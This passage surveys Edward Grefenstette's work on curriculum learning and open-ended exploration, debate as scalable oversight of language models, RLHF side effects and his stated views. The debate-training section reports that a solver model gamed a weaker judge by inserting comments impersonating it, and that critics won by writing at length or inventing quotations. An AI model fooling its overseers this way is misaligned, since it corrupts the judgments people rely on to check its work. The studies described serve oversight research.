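where T is the number of steps and the inner sum runs from step t to the end of the game. The constant λ controls how much weight errors further ahead receive. In words, the score is the average size of the agent's misjudgement, whether too hopeful or too gloomy.

This picks out levels of medium difficulty. The error is small on levels that are hopeless or easy, because the agent correctly expects to fail or succeed. It is large on levels where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. As the agent improves, the levels with high scores become harder, which creates a curriculum without anyone having to label levels by difficulty.

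The method ranks levels by score and gives the higher-ranked ones a better chance. Because a score goes out of date as the agent changes, it also reserves part of the probability for levels that the agent has not played recently:

chance of replay = (1 − ρ) × (share from score) + ρ × (share from staleness)

On the main benchmark, ρ was 0.1. At the chosen settings, the top-ranked level received about 99.9% of the score-based share of the sampling probability, so staleness accounted for much of the variety in the levels chosen. Jiang and colleagues saw gains only when they used both score and staleness.

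They tested the method on Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels they had not seen. With the test score for uniform sampling set to 100%, level replay averaged 128.3%. UCB-DrAC, the leading method at the time, which alters the training images, averaged 129.8%, and the two combined reached 176.4%.

The gains varied widely between games. Level replay alone made a statistically significant improvement on 10 of the 16. It almost tripled the result on BigFish, from 3.7 to 10.9, but made no difference on Maze. Without BigFish and Dodgeball, the combined gain over uniform sampling would be about 30% instead of 76%.

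Level replay needs a simulator that can return to a chosen level, which is impossible in the real world. The original method also had no guarantee that the agent would cope with the worst levels. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) gives one for a modified version, provided training reaches an equilibrium. Level replay has lasted better than most of the work in this section. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) still describes it as a way to choose levels, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses its sampling rule and calls it "widely adopted".

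### The argument that AI must search for its own data

Level replay chooses among levels that a simulator already provides. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that learning systems must also go looking for training data beyond what anyone has provided. The argument has four premises:

1. The variety of a model's training data limits how general it can become, however good its design and training method.
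2. Supervised learning, which includes training a language model on text from the web, normally uses a fixed dataset. Any such dataset leaves things out and goes out of date.
3. Reinforcement learning does explore, but only inside a simulator whose range of situations the designers fixed in advance.
4. A system that keeps finding new challenges at the edge of its abilities, and remembers what it learns, will eventually be able to do more than one that explores less.

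They conclude that a system becomes increasingly general "if and only if" it explores in this open-ended way. They call model A more general than model B on a set of tasks if A reaches a pass mark on more of them and does at least as well as B on the other tasks that B passes.

The paper's running example is a virtual assistant that answers questions, buys products and books taxis. If it is trained only once, on a fixed set of conversations, it will soon lack information about new products and events. Existing methods can update a model without degrading what it has already learned, but they do not determine which new data to look for. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose an outer loop that keeps searching for new data or new simulator settings, and an inner loop that trains on what the outer loop finds. Level replay belongs to the inner loop, so its results on Procgen are not evidence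 that the outer loop would work.

The weak point is "if and only if", because it is unclear who has to do the exploring. Jiang and colleagues allow the system's designer to choose the next data, and count offline data collection as part of the outer loop. On that reading, engineers who assemble a better dataset are exploring, and the conclusion is little more than that models need new data. If the system has to explore by itself, the claim is far more interesting, but language models are a strong counterexample, because they have become much more general since 2022 while people have continued to choose much of their training data.

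A defender could reply that people cannot keep this up, and that systems will have to take over the search once human effort limits progress. That may well be right, but it shows only that self-directed exploration is more efficient, not that it is strictly necessary. This weaker claim is enough to support the paper's practical recommendation to put more research into how training data is collected and scheduled.

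Level replay can be used to identify levels worth revisiting because it has a reward, a prediction to compare with it and a simulator that can return to earlier levels. An assistant in the real world may have none of these, so how it should decide what to learn about next remains a hard, open problem.

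## Language models: debate as oversight, assistants and stated views

People, like reward models, can reward a wrong answer because it looks right. The risk grows when the answer draws on knowledge that the person judging it lacks. Scalable oversight covers methods that let people or weaker models judge a system's work despite such gaps in their knowledge. In an early experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people tackle difficult tasks while chatting with an unreliable language model. The participants did much better than the model alone, and much better than they did unaided.

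In a chat like this, though, the person hears only one side. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the judge hears both sides and may recognise a flaw they would have missed if an opponent hadn't pointed it out. This works only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones.

### The 2024 debate study

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate on questions about short science-fiction stories. One question was about a narrator's attitude to a man he suspects of posing as an alien to get a job. Two debaters who could read the story argued before a judge who could not. One had to defend the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one.

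Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. The judge then read the transcript and picked an answer.

Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model defends an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer was wrong half the time. The consultant had 300 words per round, so transcripts had the same word limit under both methods.

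They also made the debaters more persuasive. In the strongest version, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument. A second copy of the model, which could not see the story, read each draft next to a stock reply from the opponent and estimated the probability that it would side with the draft. The debate used the draft with the highest probability. For the question about the supposed alien, one draft scored 99.98% and another 95.4%.

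To measure persuasiveness, they held a tournament between 20 debaters built from four language models, and turned the results into Elo ratings, which chess also uses:

chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts had a rating of 141, with plain Claude 2.1 fixed at 0. That difference corresponds to about a 69% chance of GPT-4-Turbo winning a debate against Claude 2.1. Neither the choice of drafts nor the ratings used the correct answers, which matters because nobody would have them in the situations debate is meant for.

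| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge without the story and one with the full text. The human results come from 21 judges. The human baseline of 60% used a separate batch of 24 questions, so the gain of 28 points is approximate. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because both used the same 47 questions.

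As debaters became more persuasive, model judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants, however, misled the judges more often. The presence of an opponent seems to explain the difference.

Akbir Khan led the project. According to the paper's list of contributions, Grefenstette was one of six people who "advised on research" and one of four who edited the text. The paper lists his affiliation as University College London.

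### How much the stories and quotations mattered

The judges in this study lacked information but were not necessarily worse at reasoning than the debaters. GPT-4-Turbo was both the strongest debater and the main model judge. By contrast, a person overseeing a much more capable system may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the argument.

Khan and colleagues had tried debate without hidden text, and it did not help. GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions, and on nine of them it did worse than when it answered alone. Claude 2, a weaker judge, did not benefit from reading GPT-4's arguments either. The researchers suspected Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments and suggested trying again with better models.

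Much of the judges' accuracy also came from the quotations. Model judges became less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, since this made it easier to lie about the story. They were most accurate when debaters could only quote. The prose that debaters wrote around their quotations therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. Among human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. This suggests that debate worked largely as a way to find evidence, with each side motivated to quote passages the other would prefer to omit. That is useful, but it requires a trusted text to quote from.

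The questions were also unusually clear-cut. Every annotator with unlimited time had chosen the correct answer, and each question had only one wrong option, so refuting that option was enough to establish the right answer. In a medical diagnosis with five candidates, refuting one leaves four, and the correct diagnosis may not be on the list.

Consultancy is also easy to beat. Because the consultant is wrong half the time, a judge who always believes it scores exactly 50%, and the model judges' 54% is not much better. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, so they trained a better-calibrated judge to make the comparison tougher. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reported that even with this judge, debate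 was the only method they tried in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

### Debate without a hidden text

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate more broadly than the first study had. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only where the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and elsewhere it had a small advantage or none. Where there was an article, giving it to the judge worked better than debate.

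Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, as an ordinary assistant would. A single consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and only slightly worse at accepting right ones. This is a better argument for debate than the finding that it beat consultants with assigned answers, because a model could realistically defend a false answer that it sincerely believes.

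*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model solved programming and logic problems, and a critic said whether it agreed with each solution. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, and made no difference in the other two. In the three that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement.

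Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successes also involved the most capable models. But the explanation fits the earlier results. The debaters in the story experiments had a large advantage by design, while two copies of GPT-4 arguing in front of a third had no advantage over it.

Experiments with people have had more encouraging, though modest, results. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about Covid-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. People with sceptical views gained about as much from debate as the others. The debaters again had reference sources to cite.

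Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave the debaters no privileged text. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments as topics and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after consultancy. The 16-point gain is substantial, but guessing would give 50%, so the judges still knew rather little after the debate.

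Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not statistically significant. Any plan to replace human judges with weaker models would need to address this inconsistency.

Neither experiment tested what happens as the gap in ability between judge and debaters widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) modelled this using Elo ratings for general ability. It estimated that with a gap of 400 points, oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, while none of the other three methods would exceed 13.5%. But debate's success rate also fell as the overseen system became stronger.

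### Training models to win debates

The 2024 study ended with the hope that training models to be persuasive in debates would make them more truthful. Its evidence came from picking the best of a few drafts, which selects for persuasiveness much less strongly than training does. Reinforcement learning can run for thousands of steps, giving a model far more opportunity to find arguments that fool the judge.

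In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) approximated training both sides of the debate by selecting among drafts, which takes less compute. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but making the critic better at winning brought little further improvement.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed during the experiment, judged whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour. In the debate version, the solver model also played a critic, which received the remaining share as its reward.

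Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it, at first occasionally and eventually in almost every solution. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. The solver's peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

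This is the best evidence so far for the hope in the 2024 study, but the result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic learned to write at great length, which convinced the judge, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will fool the judge unless something restrains them. Their limits of up to 150 words worked, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic also learned to invent quotations from the solution, which the quotation checker in the 2024 study would have flagged.

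So the claim that persuasion leads to truth holds only under certain rules. In the story experiments, a strict word limit and checked quotations blocked two of the easiest ways to win dishonestly. In mathematics, researchers can use an answer key to tell when a judge has been fooled. It remains unknown how well debate training works on matters of judgement, which have no answer key.

### Human feedback and writing assistants

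Most language models learn from human feedback without any debate. People compare answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Grefenstette, Robert Kirk and others studied the side effects in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, which they released in 2023 and presented at a conference in 2024. They found that, compared with training on example answers alone, human feedback helped models cope with unfamiliar inputs but made their outputs less varied. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which cites the study, examines the loss of variety in models trained on automatically checked answers.

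Variety matters for a writing assistant because a text can be improved in many ways, with no definitive ranking of them. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025) studied models that suggest edits to a document and make them on their own. They compared Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on the range of edits they tried, how well they matched human preferences, and whether repeated editing improved the text. The paper's main contribution is a framework for testing such assistants. The framework addresses a problem from Grefenstette's earlier work on exploration, which is how a system should improve when nobody can define success.

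An assistant working through a long task also has to decide how much to think before acting. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), Paglieri, Grefenstette and colleagues argue that an agent should make a new plan only when the expected improvement outweighs the extra computation and the erratic behaviour that constant replanning can cause. They trained agents to make a plan, follow it and replan only when necessary, and these agents did better than agents that never planned.

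Another group later reached a compatible result in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model to decide at each turn whether to plan. Reinforcement learning made its plans 22.8% longer on average but barely changed how often it planned.

### What Grefenstette has said about AI

Grefenstette writes in his published statement of research interests that he wants to build systems that match or exceed human abilities on tasks that make humanity better, and that learn in "more human-like and human-aligned ways". He does not define "human-aligned". In AI safety, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue what people intend, whereas his phrase describes how a system learns. OxAI Society's advertisement for his November 2025 talk in Oxford used similar wording, but it is not a record of what he said there.

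Grefenstette's job notices are more specific about the role he wants AI to play. In his September 2023 notice, he wrote of agents that support humans. In March 2025, he described the team's subject as agents that help people get better at "doing things we love". On 21 July 2025, he advertised on Bluesky for researchers to build open-ended agents that help people do human things better, "rather than replace them".

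A system that exceeds human ability at a task can usually do it without a human, whatever its designers intended. Whether it assists people or replaces them then depends partly on the employers who buy it. In these recruitment notices, Grefenstette states which outcome he prefers but does not explain how to bring it about.

He has said more about language models. In November 2024, introducing a study he had co-written with Laura Ruis and others, he wrote that, whatever people think about whether these models can reason, "they clearly can solve some reasoning problems". The study found that models draw on examples of procedures in their training data when they reason, and do not simply retrieve memorised answers. The next month he advised researchers to be "constructively skeptical" by building with language models, finding where they fail, and working out whether each failure is systemic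 or temporary. He argued that researchers who do this are well placed to build whatever comes next, or to benefit if the models keep improving.

He also wrote in November 2024 that artificial general intelligence, "whatever that means for you", would come from better minmax objectives, in which one player tries to minimise what another tries to maximise. It is unclear how seriously he meant this, since he had asked his followers the day before whether Bluesky was a place for jokes or for balanced opinions.

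While at Cohere, he discussed related topics at greater length on two podcasts. On Machine Learning Street Talk in February 2023, he spent nearly ten minutes on human feedback and another six on intelligence and agency. In his interview with The Gradient, he discussed human feedback, the limits of scaling and consciousness, and replied to the "stochastic parrots" criticism that language models only imitate patterns in text. The published outlines list these topics but not his positions.

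There is little record of his own views on catastrophic risk, regulation or the pace of AI development. His Bluesky posts from August 2023 to July 2025 are mostly about research and recruitment. In November 2024 he suggested that he might keep his "spicy takes", which he described as mainly rage about politics, for Twitter. His advisory role in the debate study does not establish his position on these issues, because researchers can want better oversight whether they think disaster is likely or unlikely.
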